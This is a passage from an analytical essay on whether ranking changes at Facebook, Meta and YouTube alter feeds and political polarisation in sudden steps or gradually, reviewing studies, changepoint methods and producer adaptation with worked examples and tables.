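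daily users = 100 − 0.001(w − 15)²

The result is 99.80 at w = 1 and 99.78 at w = 30. The platform can multiply the weight by thirty and lose about 0.03% of its daily users, a drop most tests would miss. Real platforms may well be in this position, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the effect of weights on retention is hard to estimate and that companies can test only a small part of the possible combinations.

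The compounding argument has the same problem, because a year of launches might raise time spent by 35% without moving the share of quarrelsome posts in any consistent direction. If each of 300 launches moves that share by 0.1 percentage points, up or down at random, the typical net change is 0.1 × √300, or about 1.7 points. If all 300 raise it, the change is 30 points. Which case is closer to reality depends on how quarrels relate to the ranking goal, and the evidence is mixed. Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tend to be of lower quality, so launches chosen on a week or two of clicks and comments should lower quality. But participants also generally believed that giving weight to quality increases long-run retention, so a company that tracks retention in its holdout groups should raise quality again.

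A company with a constant goal may therefore correct a bad weight, but slowly. Users stayed just as active when Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, but by then publishers and political parties had spent more than two years posting under a weight that the company's goal had never required.

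## The case that ranking changes alter feeds more than society

When the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that MSI had made Facebook an angrier place, a company spokesperson responded in part by telling Fox Business that "certain partisan divisions in our society have been growing for many decades", since long before such platforms existed.

A third view holds that ranking changes affect feeds much more than they affect society. A new formula may reorder feeds overnight, but on this view opinions and loyalties come mainly from elsewhere, and people look for content that suits them whatever the formula. The other two views, that ranking pushes society in steps or continuously, both assume that ranking substantially affects society.

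### Polarisation before Facebook

As Facebook claims, affective polarisation in the United States was already growing before the site opened in 2004. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards others, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, estimate that the average American gap was 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020.

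But the three economists fitted separate trends before and after 2000 and found that the gap grew by only 0.28 points a year in the first period and 0.93 in the second. On those trends, it grew about 6 points in the 22 years to 2000 and nearly 19 in the next 20. The economists chose 2000 as the dividing line, so the figures do not show when the faster growth began, and it may have begun before anyone had a ranked feed.

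Evidence from other countries supports the third view better. The economists combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies. Over about four decades, polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and fell in the other six, including Britain, Sweden and Germany. The economists found no significant link between the trend in polarisation and the trend in the share of people who get news online, although a link would be expected if online platforms were the main cause. They did find a significant link with the trend in elite polarisation, meaning the distance between the parties' politicians (p = 0.011).

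Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, as Boxell and colleagues acknowledge. The nine-country draft of *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020) concluded more firmly that the pattern fitted poorly with universal changes such as the arrival of the internet. In the published version, the trend after 2000 is upward in all twelve countries except Britain and Germany. Only the American rise is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a platform effect that began in the 2000s would not show up in a four-decade average.

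In an earlier study, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, the same economists compared age groups within the United States using an index built from eight measures of polarisation (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017). Between 1996 and 2016, the index rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who use the internet and social media far more (Brown University, 2017). The same pattern held for all but one of the eight measures, and in their model the internet accounted for only a small share of the recent growth in polarisation.

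This evidence is a serious problem for the view that feeds are the main cause of American polarisation. It is less informative about particular releases, because the data end before MSI and measure who is online rather than how platforms rank what people see.

### Do viewers lead or follow?

According to the demand-side argument, a change in ranking might matter little because people choose what they watch and read. If a platform demotes angry politics, a person who wants it can still find it through subscriptions, searches or links from other sites. If the platform promotes it, a person who dislikes it scrolls past.

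Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that much of the far-right audience could have existed before YouTube but lacked media that matched its views. They point to job losses and social isolation as reasons people become receptive. In their account, YouTube let creators meet this existing demand, because hours of video were cheap to produce and creators could live on donations from devoted fans.

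Views of the extreme right's videos had already been falling since the middle of 2017 when YouTube began demoting borderline content in January 2019. In the two years before the study, most of the growth in right-wing viewing came from mainstream conservatives who had joined the platform. Ranking still matters in Munger and Phillips's account, because recommendations give a fringe creator the same chance as an established one of appearing beside a popular video. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) later made audience measurement the key mechanism of the account. Creators learn what viewers want largely from counts of likes and views, which also reflect what YouTube chose to recommend.

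*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News made up 11% of their YouTube viewing. Users whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up 0.05% of the panel, and their number declined slightly after late 2016. Videos did not become more extreme during a session, as they would be expected to if recommendations were steering people toward extreme content. Viewers of far-right videos also visited far-right sites outside YouTube.

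The same records contain some evidence that demand was not stable. Over the four years, far-right channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, and the share of "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposition to progressive social movements, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%. These shares are small, but about 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video in an average month.

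### Bots that copy real viewers

Browsing records show what people watched but not what they would have watched if they had simply accepted YouTube's suggestions. For Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, researchers used automated accounts to make that comparison. They took the histories of 125 real viewers, 93 of them people who watched mostly far-right news. For each viewer, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One then carried on with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others followed rules: take the top "up next" suggestion, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the home page. The researchers then calculated

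preference = partisanship of the person's own choices − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive number means that the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube suggested. The baseline estimate was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the home page, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos, so YouTube's suggestions moderated the heaviest viewers of those videos most. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the home page.

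This is the best evidence that YouTube's recommendations mostly follow users' preferences, but it has two limits here. It describes YouTube after the 2019 changes, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues warn that the earlier system may have behaved differently, which nobody can now test. Viewers also made their choices after years of recommendations, so the formula counts any taste that earlier versions of the ranking helped form as the viewers' own preference.

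Other researchers reached less reassuring conclusions. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) traced commenters and found that many who commented on alt-right videos had previously commented on milder channels. Munger and Phillips accept this overlap but describe the "radicalization pipeline" as a narrative inspired by press coverage, not a theory. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) used automated accounts trained to have political leanings and found ideologically biased recommendations on the home page and in "up next". Hosseinmardi and colleagues answer that biased recommendations show an effect of the ranking only if they are more biased than what the user would have picked anyway.

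In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) also question the demand-side argument. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion and immigration, and collected their YouTube histories in between. Channels favoured by people who had become more extreme produced content with 39.8% more anger than channels favoured by people whose views had held steady. Over time, what channels produced predicted what people watched more strongly than what people watched predicted what channels produced, although for anger the prediction ran both ways among people who became more extreme.

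The study labelled participants "more extreme" if their shift was more than one standard deviation above the average. That group made up 14.4% of participants, but the figure is not a rate of radicalisation, because about 16% of people in any bell-shaped distribution meet that criterion. Only 52 of those labelled had watched enough videos for the analysis. The anger in the videos they watched fell by 31% between the first quarter of the year and the last, which does not suggest that their viewing was steadily radicalising them. However, the finding that production leads consumption is a problem for an explanation based purely on demand, because ranking could influence viewers by influencing creators.

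### From a recommendation to an opinion

Even if ranking changes what people watch, it may not change what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site built to look like YouTube. In the first three, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. Either two or three of the four suggestions agreed with the video they had just seen, depending on the group they were in.

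The effect shrank at each stage, from recommendations to viewing to attitudes. The slanted list raised the like-minded share of suggestions from 50% to 75%. It raised the liberal share of what liberals watched by 6 percentage points, and the conservative share of what conservatives watched by 12. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, liberals' attitudes did not change significantly in any of the three experiments, and conservatives' changed significantly in only one, by 0.03. Moderates' attitudes also changed significantly only once, by 0.05. The fourth experiment, which showed some people increasingly extreme videos, did not reveal large effects either.

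These results support the third view more strongly for opinions than for viewing. Participants chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random, so the suggestions affected what they watched at least as much as their politics did.

Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues argue that this is long by the standards of persuasion research, where they found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and clips of about a minute have shifted attitudes in some studies. But Liu and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out effects from months of viewing, or on small groups of susceptible people.

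### Three posts in a hundred

A simpler reason to expect small effects on Facebook is that users see little political content there. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) reports Meta's estimate that such content makes up about 3% of what users see in their feeds. As a hypothetical example, a user who sees 200 posts a day would see six political ones, and a ranking change might raise the number of hostile ones from two to three. One extra hostile post in 200 seems unlikely to change anyone's politics within weeks.

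If this argument is right, a step change in the ranking objective affects opinion less than it affects the feed. The objective may change in a single day and the order of the feed soon after, but only a small part of the feed is political, and each post only slightly affects attitudes that most people formed years ago. Any remaining effect on opinion might be real but too small to detect in a survey.

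Meta's figure, however, comes from a November 2022 update, four months after the company cut political content worldwide, so politics may have been scarce on Facebook partly because of a ranking change. The cut reduced the average reach of re-elected Italian members of parliament by as much as 72%. Meta has also published little about how it decides what counts as political.

### Heavy users, politicians and slow trends

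Individual feeds can also differ widely from the 3% average. If a tenth of users see 60% of all political posts, politics makes up 18% of their feeds and about 1.3% of everyone else's. In the example above, the same release would show each heavy user six more hostile posts a day, and everyone else less than half a post more. This would barely show up in surveys of the whole population, but a few very angry people can still disrupt a meeting or threaten a candidate.

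Social media could also affect people who don't use it through politicians and journalists. If a party hardens its tone because hostile posts do well on Facebook, voters will hear that tone on television whether or not they use the platform. Gentzkow acknowledged in an essay on the age comparison that effects on the young could reach the old in this way. Elite polarisation was one of the factors most closely linked with public polarisation across the twelve countries, although voters may be influencing politicians instead. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists conceded that such spillovers were possible, but wrote that they would need to be "quite large" relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main driver of polarisation.

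Experiments also provide evidence that social media has some effect on polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that both social media and general internet use increased polarisation in the causal studies from established democracies. This evidence concerns whether people use these services at all, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. In one two-month experiment, exposure to opposing news on Facebook reduced hostility between parties.

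Ranking could still have caused part of the later growth in a trend that began before Facebook. If it accounted for a quarter of the American rise since 2000, it would add about 0.23 points a year, too little to notice from one year to the next but nearly five points over twenty years. The American series has only five surveys after 2000, too few to distinguish a jump in January 2018 from a gradual rise.

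## Do feeds and engagement jump when a change is released?

Surveys of how people feel about political parties are too infrequent to show when a jump happened, but every Facebook post has a date and a reaction count. If Facebook's 2018 change to meaningful social interactions (MSI) altered feeds within weeks, the effect should be visible in these counts. None of the four relevant studies of Facebook posts found a clear jump in January 2018. Much larger changes followed when the company, now Meta, began reducing political content in 2021. Reactions to American news and views of Italian politicians' posts both fell by more than 70%, but in stages over about two years. Views in Italy recovered only partly after Meta reversed the policy in January 2025.

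### Testing a date and searching for one

A researcher who knows the date of a release can run an interrupted time series analysis. She fits a trend to the data from before the date, extends it, and compares the extension with what happened next. In its simplest form the model is

outcome(t) = a + bt + c·after + d·t·after

where t counts the weeks since the release (negative before it), and "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The old trend is a + bt. The number c measures the step, and d measures the change in slope, which is the ramp.

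Suppose a page gets 100 views a day, growing by 0.5 a week, when a release comes. If the release cuts daily views by 20 at once (c = −20) and slows their growth by 0.3 a week (d = −0.3), then ten weeks later the page gets 82 views a day where the old trend would have given 105. The step accounts for 20 of the missing views and the ramp for 3. Comparing the average for the 20 weeks before the release with the average for the 20 weeks after would show a fall of only 13, because the old growth trend offsets part of the loss.

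The method needs the right date, which outsiders seldom have. It also credits the release with anything else that happened from that date on.

Changepoint detection looks for jumps without being given a release date. The software tries different ways of cutting a series into segments, measures how badly an average or a trend line fits each segment, adds a penalty for every cut, and picks the option with the lowest total. Suppose eight weeks of data are 10, 11, 9, 10, 6, 5, 7 and 6. The squared errors around a single average of 8 add up to 36. With one cut after the fourth week, the averages are 10 and 6 and the errors add up to 4. If the penalty is 10 per cut, the total is 14 with one cut and 36 with none. A second cut could reduce the errors by at most 4 but would add another 10 in penalty, so the software reports one changepoint.

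The same procedure can fit steps to a steady trend. Suppose a series falls by exactly one a week, from 12 to 1, and the penalty stays at 10. If the software can use only flat segments, the best fit has three, with changepoints after the fourth and eighth weeks, even though the rate of decline never changed. If the segments can slope, one straight line fits perfectly and there are no changepoints. A list of changepoints is therefore weak evidence of steps unless we know what kind of segment the software was allowed to use.

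### Facebook after January 2018

Zaman and colleagues, who called the effect of MSI "immediate", tested for a change at its known release date. They recruited 1,115 Americans who shared lists of the public pages and groups they followed, 251,220 in all. They sampled a tenth of these, collected 193 million posts from 2012 to mid-2023, and used a language model to label each post as political or not. They then fitted a statistical model to the trend and seasonal pattern before the release and used it to predict the share of political posts without MSI. The actual share was 15.5% higher than predicted over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a predicted share of 16% would have become about 18.5% in the first year.

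The second figure averages the gap over all four years. If the predicted share was roughly constant, the gap averaged (4 × 22.1 − 15.5)/3 = 24.3% in years two to four. It kept growing after the first year, but the two averages do not show whether it began with a jump. Suppose the gap after t months is J + A(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where J is the initial jump, A is the size of the gradual adaptation that follows, and τ sets how long the adaptation takes. Both a gap with no jump (J = 0, A = 24.6%, τ = 4.8 months) and one with a jump (J = 9.2%, A = 17.1%, τ = 12 months) average 15.5% in the first year and 24.3% over the next three.

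A bigger difficulty is that Zaman and colleagues counted what pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. They estimate that the number of political posts stayed within 1% of the prediction. If the political share rose by 15.5%, the total number of posts must have been about 13% below the prediction, and nearly all the missing posts were non-political. They conclude that MSI "filtered out" non-political content. But a ranking formula can't remove published posts from the count. It can only rank them lower in feeds, after which the page may decide to publish less. If MSI caused the shift, it did so at least partly by changing what pages and groups published, and that kind of response takes time.

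Another weakness of the sample is that the lists apparently show what people followed when they took part, so a page someone dropped in 2019 is missing and one first followed in 2022 counts for the whole decade. The long windows also overlap with other events. The first year includes the November 2018 midterm elections, and the four-year window also includes the start of the pandemic, the 2020 presidential election and Meta's first cuts to political content. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge these overlaps and describe their results as directional evidence, not precise estimates.

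In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) searched for the dates of changes instead of assuming them. They distrusted the announced dates because Facebook may roll out a change in stages, before or after announcing it, and because users may take time to respond. Their data cover 5.2 million posts by 40 American news outlets, including Fox News and the Associated Press, between January 2016 and February 2025. They had view counts for only some posts, so they used reactions as a proxy for views. The correlation between the two was 0.79 where both were available.

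Their software, first published as a tool for analysing satellite data, allowed each segment to slope, so a steady decline would not have produced false steps. They ran it 1,000 times, because it relies on random sampling, and kept the dates at which a changepoint within two weeks either side was at least as likely as not. It found eleven. A separate model then estimated the average number of reactions per post between changepoints, giving a small outlet about as much say as a large one. The first four changepoints came before the cuts to political content:

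| Changepoint | Likely range | Reactions per post | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2016 | 6 June – 14 August | 2,043 → 3,253 | +59% | 0.005 |
| 6 March 2017 | 20 February – 7 May | 3,253 → 1,963 | −40% | 0.001 |
| 19 March 2018 | 5 February – 22 April | 1,963 → 1,551 | −21% | 0.51 |
| 13 April 2020 | 16 March – 24 May | 1,551 → 2,397 | +55% | 0.011 |

Three of the four changepoints follow the American electoral calendar, with reactions rising for the campaigns of 2016 and 2020 and falling after Donald Trump took office. The fourth, in March 2018, is the only one that could be due to MSI. Its likely range begins 25 days after the 11 January announcement, which fits Facebook's release over several weeks. But the 21% fall in reactions is not statistically significant, and Talaga and colleagues write that reactions per post did not change substantively. The software could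 still find a changepoint because it also took into account trends and how widely reactions varied between posts.

The result is not significant, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 45% to a rise of 14%, so the data are compatible with a large loss for news pages and with none. In the point estimates, reactions fell by 35% for outlets that independent raters put in the middle tier of quality and by 24% for the best, but did not fall for the worst. One would expect this pattern if MSI rewarded sensational pages, but none of the three estimates is significant.

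The largest effect that anyone has linked to MSI came much later in the year. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) tracks the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local party organisations. Near the end of 2018, posts by local Republican parties began to draw far more comments, shares and reactions than those by local Democratic parties. In the first half of 2019, the Republicans' total shares doubled relative to the Democrats', although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers used a changepoint model to estimate when the shift began, and they consider the timing consistent with press reports about Facebook's 2018 changes.

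Reuning and colleagues found the pattern only on Facebook, which counts against a purely political explanation, since a surge of Republican enthusiasm should have shown up on other platforms too. The timing gives less support to MSI as the cause. Facebook announced the change in January, and the gap opened some ten months later, around the midterm elections in which the Democrats won the House of Representatives. One of Facebook's mid-year adjustments to MSI may have mattered more than the January release, or the Republican pages may have needed most of a year to find what worked. Reuning and colleagues claim only that it "seems possible" that the ranking change was responsible, and the dates don't support a much stronger claim.

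### Meta's reduction of political content

On 10 February 2021, five weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook announced that it would test showing less political content. Mark Zuckerberg said this was what users wanted. The main change was to give predicted comments and shares less weight when ranking posts that software had classified as political. The first tests covered the United States, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia. More countries followed in the autumn, and on 19 July 2022 Meta announced that the policy applied worldwide. In April 2023 it described a further shift from engagement towards user survey results, and it stopped showing people several political posts in a row.

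Giglietto used Meta's research library, which gives each post's view count, to measure how this affected Italian politicians. A post gets a view each time it appears on a screen for at least a quarter of a second. He collected 2.5 million posts by 901 accounts from January 2021 to November 2025. To find the dates of any changes, he used 281 members of parliament who won seats in both 2018 and 2022, so that changes in who was posting could not affect the average. He ran two changepoint methods on their weekly views, reactions, shares and comments, and kept only the dates that both methods found.

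The table sets his results, and those of Talaga and colleagues for American news from 2021 on, beside Meta's announcements.

| Meta's announcement | Reactions to US news posts | Views of re-elected Italian MPs' posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2021: first tests | 1 March 2021, −18% (not significant) | none |
| 31 August 2021: less weight on comments and shares; 13 October: more countries | 26 July 2021, −9% (not significant) | 19 September 2021, −51% |
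| 24 May 2022: wider tests; 19 July: worldwide | 11 April 2022, −34% | none |
| No announcement | 31 October 2022, −29% (not significant) | 1 January 2023, −43% |
| 20 April 2023: fewer political posts in a row | 26 June 2023, −39% | none |
| 29 February 2024: end of Facebook's News tab | 1 April 2024, +22% (not significant) | none |
| 7 January 2025: reversal | 9 December 2024, +88% | 9 March 2025, +135% |

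American news posts went from 2,397 reactions in the months before March 2021 to 520 in the second half of 2023 and early 2024, a fall of 78%. In Italy, the average post by a re-elected MP dropped from 53,368 views to 26,079 and then to 14,869, a total fall of 72%. Falls this large leave little doubt that something changed. Talaga and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations and found that the outlets posted about as often as before, visits to a group of their websites held roughly steady, Facebook kept its American users, and the share of Americans who got news there rose slightly.

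However, the 78% fall depends on the starting point. The starting level of 2,397 reactions per post comes from a period that included the pandemic, the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. In the two years before that, the outlets received only 1,551 reactions per post, and measured from this calmer period the fall is 66%. The two statistically significant stages, in April 2022 and June 2023, would by themselves have cut reactions by 59%.

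Some of the decline also has little to do with the policy. In February 2021 Facebook was testing it on only a small percentage of American users. If that was 5%, even a complete ban on news in their feeds could not have lowered average views by more than about 5%. The 18% drop that month therefore probably reflects people losing interest after the election.

To separate the policy's effect from general trends on Facebook, Talaga and colleagues compared the news outlets with 21 pages unrelated to news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. The two groups had moved roughly in parallel until early 2021. Between the peak for news and its lowest point, reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78%, so reactions to news fell by 88% relative to them (0.22/1.78 = 0.12). A general decline in reactions to posts is therefore very unlikely to explain the drop for news.

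But the relative figure probably overstates what the policy did. At the April 2022 changepoint, reactions to news fell by a third while reactions to the entertainment and sports pages rose by half, so the rise accounts for about half of the relative loss. Reducing news frees too little space in the feed to explain a rise that large. If news and politics took up 6% of a feed and fell to 1%, the rest would gain about 5%. Something else must have increased reactions to the entertainment and sports pages, possibly another ranking change by Meta at about the same time.

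Italy's dates are even harder to match with Meta's. The first drop came 303 days before the company announced that the policy was worldwide, and the Italian data show no change at the announcement. Giglietto's explanation is that Italy received the policy in the expansion of autumn 2021. His methods also found a smaller changepoint that November, which he treats as the end of the same rollout. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can confirm it, because the company did not say which countries it had added. The policy is also missing from the reports Meta filed under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to disclose how they handle risks such as those to elections.

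No announcement matches the second Italian fall, dated to New Year's Day 2023. Italy had held a general election in September 2022, and MPs' views rose around it. Giglietto thinks it most likely that Meta suspended the policy for the election and then restored it, though he concedes that voters losing interest would look the same. Thirteen detections support this date, which he rates as very strong agreement, but they are not independent, because reactions, shares and comments on the same posts tend to move together. They are also spread over fifteen weeks, from 30 October to 12 February. A single switch should have produced a tighter cluster, so the spread looks more like a gradual decline in views over the winter.

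Talaga and colleagues also found a changepoint in late 2022 but could not identify a clear cause. Its likely date range overlaps with the Italian changepoint in November. Changepoints at about the same time in two countries and on two kinds of page would be an odd coincidence, so Meta may have changed its ranking then without announcing it. But both countries also held elections that autumn, which could explain the changepoints instead.

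Zaman and colleagues also examined the 2021 cuts but found that the number of political posts fell by only about half a percent, with no significant change in the political share of posts. (Their appendix contradicts the main text on the share, reporting that it fell for most groups of users, by 13% for people over 65.) They infer that the cuts probably had a negligible effect on what users saw, but the data on views and reactions show a large one. Pages kept publishing about politics while Facebook showed those posts to far fewer people, which a count of published posts cannot detect. Because this measure missed the largest known change in the visibility of political content, its 2018 results are weak evidence of how feeds looked after MSI.

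The fall was gradual largely because Meta released one policy in stages, applying it to some users before others and tightening it along the way. In the United States, reactions dropped by a third or more at two dates fourteen months apart, but yearly averages would make the two drops look like one gradual decline.

### The reversal and the missing views

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would phase political content back in with a "more personalized approach". Posts from political accounts that a person follows would rank more like other posts. A reversal helps test whether the earlier change caused the fall, because a coincidence that explains the fall is unlikely to explain the recovery as well.

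Reactions to American news almost doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, the largest proportional change between any two neighbouring periods in the data. The estimated changepoint is 9 December, four weeks before Kaplan's announcement, though the likely range runs to 12 January and so just includes it. The data end on 13 February, nine weeks after the changepoint, and those weeks include Trump's second inauguration. The gain is no longer significant when compared with the non-news pages (p = 0.295). The change of president may therefore explain as much of the rise as the change in ranking.

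In the Italian data, which run nine months longer, the rebound comes on 9 March 2025, two months after the announcement. MPs' views per post more than doubled but settled at 34,918, or 65% of their early 2021 level. Prominent politicians without a seat in parliament recovered to 69% of theirs. Accounts that Giglietto classes as extremist, mostly anti-establishment and vaccine-sceptic pages, had lost only a quarter of their views per post but recovered none of that loss.

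However, the other measures for the re-elected MPs tell a different story. Giglietto's averages per post are:

| | January – September 2021 | January 2023 – March 2025 | From March 2025 | Latest level as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 53,368 | 14,869 | 34,918 | 65% |
| Shares | 156 | 44 | 142 | 91% |
| Reactions | 948 | 397 | 1,200 | 127% |
| Comments | 227 | 111 | 370 | 163% |

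In 2021 the MPs got about 18 reactions for every thousand views. They got 27 during the cuts and 34 after the reversal, possibly because Facebook now shows political posts mainly to people who follow and like the politician, and this smaller audience reacts more. Reactions were therefore a poor guide to views over these years. They fell by 58% when views fell by 72%, and after the reversal anyone who had only reaction counts would have concluded that Italian MPs had more than recovered. The American results are based entirely on reactions. If the ratio of reactions to views also rose there, views fell by even more than the 78% drop in reactions, and the rebound in early 2025 was smaller than it looked.

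Several things could explain why a third of the Italian views are still missing. Meta may still limit how often it shows political posts to people who do not follow the politician. Users may have lost the habit of reading such posts, or never regained the high interest they had in early 2021, during the pandemic. The baseline covers only 37 weeks, all in 2021, so it is unclear whether it was a normal level. Meta's library also counts paid and unpaid views together. If MPs had been buying a third of their views in 2021 and had since stopped, that alone would explain the remaining gap. Giglietto doubts that advertising explains the overall pattern, since politicians with very different budgets lost views at the same time, but he had no spending data to check.

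The gap matters for the view that large releases move society to a new level where it stays. If reach does not return to what it was when a platform withdraws a change, a temporary release can have a permanent effect. The Italian data are consistent with this, but they would look the same if Meta had withdrawn only part of the change.

### How easily dates coincide

Talaga and colleagues compiled 399 announcements by Facebook and Meta about their policies between 1 January 2016 and 13 February 2025, a span of 3,332 days. A window of 30 days either side of a given date is 61 days long, so on average it contains

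399 × 61/3,332 ≈ 7.3 announcements.

Whatever date a changepoint method finds, there will almost always be an announcement nearby to explain it. If announcements fall at random, the number in a window follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−average). A researcher can lower that chance by counting only major announcements:

| Announcements counted | Average within 30 days | Chance of at least one |
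|---|---|---|
| 399 | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 40 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 17% |

Even with only 40 major changes in nine years, a date picked at random has about a 50% chance of a match. Talaga and colleagues matched by hand, looking for major changes within one or two months of each changepoint, which widens the window further. They also considered whether the direction made sense, which rules out some false matches. For example, reactions to news rose in April 2024, a month after Meta announced the end of the News tab, and the researchers attributed the rise to the presidential campaign instead. But checking the direction does not help much if the list of changes is long. If half of the 399 announcements should raise reactions to news and half should lower them, a random date would still have a suitable one within 30 days 97% of the time.

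Two studies covering 2016 show how much the explanation for a jump depends on the researcher's judgement. On 29 June, Facebook announced that it would favour posts from friends over posts from pages. Talaga and colleagues found a changepoint nine days earlier, after which reactions to news rose. They attributed the rise to the election campaign, since the ranking change should have reduced those reactions. Zaman and colleagues found that political posts rose 4.2% above the prediction in the year after the change. They attributed this to the ranking change, though they called the result paradoxical. The campaign is the simpler explanation for both increases.

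A matching date is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the evidence is stronger when several predictions hold at once, as they did for the cuts to political content. News fell while other pages rose, and politicians and news outlets both lost, with both partly recovering within about two months either side of the reversal. For MSI, the published evidence is a non-significant dip in March, a shift in what pages published that a model detects only over whole years, and a Republican advantage at the end of the year. One release may have caused all three, but they did not appear at the same time.

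Researchers could also test their methods by running them on dates when no change was released. If they find an effect as large as MSI's at 30 of 100 randomly chosen dates, the MSI estimate is very weak evidence that MSI had an effect. Zaman and colleagues mention such placebo tests but do not report the results.

### Release logs, views and holdouts

Facebook could settle most of these questions with records it presumably keeps. The first is a log of releases that gives the share of users on the new ranking in each country on each day. Suppose a change halves the views of political posts among users who have it, and Facebook extends it from 1% of users to 10%, then to 50% and then to everyone. Average views on the corresponding days should be 0.5%, 5%, 25% and 50% below their starting level. An election or a war would not change views on that schedule. If views stop falling once everyone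 has the change, the effect on the feed was a step. If they go on falling for months, users or producers are adapting to it, and the size of the later decline measures the ramp.

A log is of little use without view counts, and reactions cannot replace them, for the reasons seen in the Italian figures. The counts would need to separate paid views from unpaid ones, and followers' views from strangers'. The second split would show whether Meta's personalised approach restored Italian MPs' reach among their own followers but not among the wider public.

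The third is a holdout group that Facebook keeps for several years. It would miss changes in what producers post, but this makes it a clean test of the ranking itself. Suppose Meta had kept 1% of Italian users on the ranking of early 2021. If those users now also see a third fewer posts from MPs than they did then, the MPs or public interest caused the drop in views, not the ranking. If they still see as many as in 2021, Meta has not fully undone its policy.

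## Do the people who make content adapt at once or slowly?

The few studies of content producers suggest that how quickly they adapt depends on who they are and how they learn of the change. Large newspapers seem to have changed their Facebook headlines within two weeks of an announcement, whereas most YouTube creators in one German sample overlooked a profitable rule until a new tool made it visible. Holdout groups and view counts show what a new ranking does to viewers, but not how soon producers change what they post. Hardly anyone has measured whether producers return to their old habits when a platform withdraws a reward.

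### How a new rule spreads among producers

If a platform starts to reward quarrelsome posts, the few producers who already write them get more likes and shares. These counts are public, so others notice and copy the style. Producers who do not copy it lose reach, and some eventually post less or give up, while newcomers use the style from the start. An editor can rewrite a headline the same day, but a publisher that needs a video team may take months to hire one, and a failing page can survive for years.

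A small model shows how these processes add up. Let x be the share of posts that are quarrelsome, and suppose that copying and uneven reach multiply the odds of a quarrelsome post by the same factor every month:

x/(1 − x) after t months = x₀/(1 − x₀) × (1 + s)ᵗ

Here x₀ is the share on the day of the release and s is the monthly advantage of quarrelling. The table uses invented values, with x₀ = 5% and s = 30%. In the last two columns, the platform changes the rule again after a year.

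| Months after release | Reward stays | Reward ends after month 12 | Penalty of equal strength after month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 18 | 86% | 55% | 20% |
| 24 | 97% | 55% | 5% |

The rule changes in a day, but the share rises by only 1.4 points in the first month and 6.5 in the twelfth, when there are many more successful examples to copy. A changepoint method might therefore date the shift to months after the release. Such a lag could explain why the advantage of local Republican pages on Facebook appeared some ten months after January 2018, though the midterm elections could too. Merely ending the reward leaves the share at 55%, because the two styles then do equally well and nobody has a reason to switch back.

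Real producers learn less smoothly than this. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer on disinformation with just under 2,500 Instagram followers lists what she has tried to please the ranking, including whispered voice-overs, picture carousels and clips set to trending audio. Her videos usually get a few thousand views, but one that took hours to make had 788 after more than a week. She could not tell whether Meta was limiting her subject or the video had flopped. She complains that the rules differ between platforms and change "regularly and opaquely", so a rule may no longer apply by the time she has learned it. She also refuses to write clickbait, so some producers will not adapt even when they know what would work.

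### Newspaper headlines after July 2022

The most precisely dated evidence comes from American newspapers. In the working paper *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven newspapers and linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts. Shen scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. For example, the headline of one New York Times story online and on Facebook described a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and scored −7.17 (left-leaning). The print headline used the phrase "Dismantling the Care Act" and scored 0.

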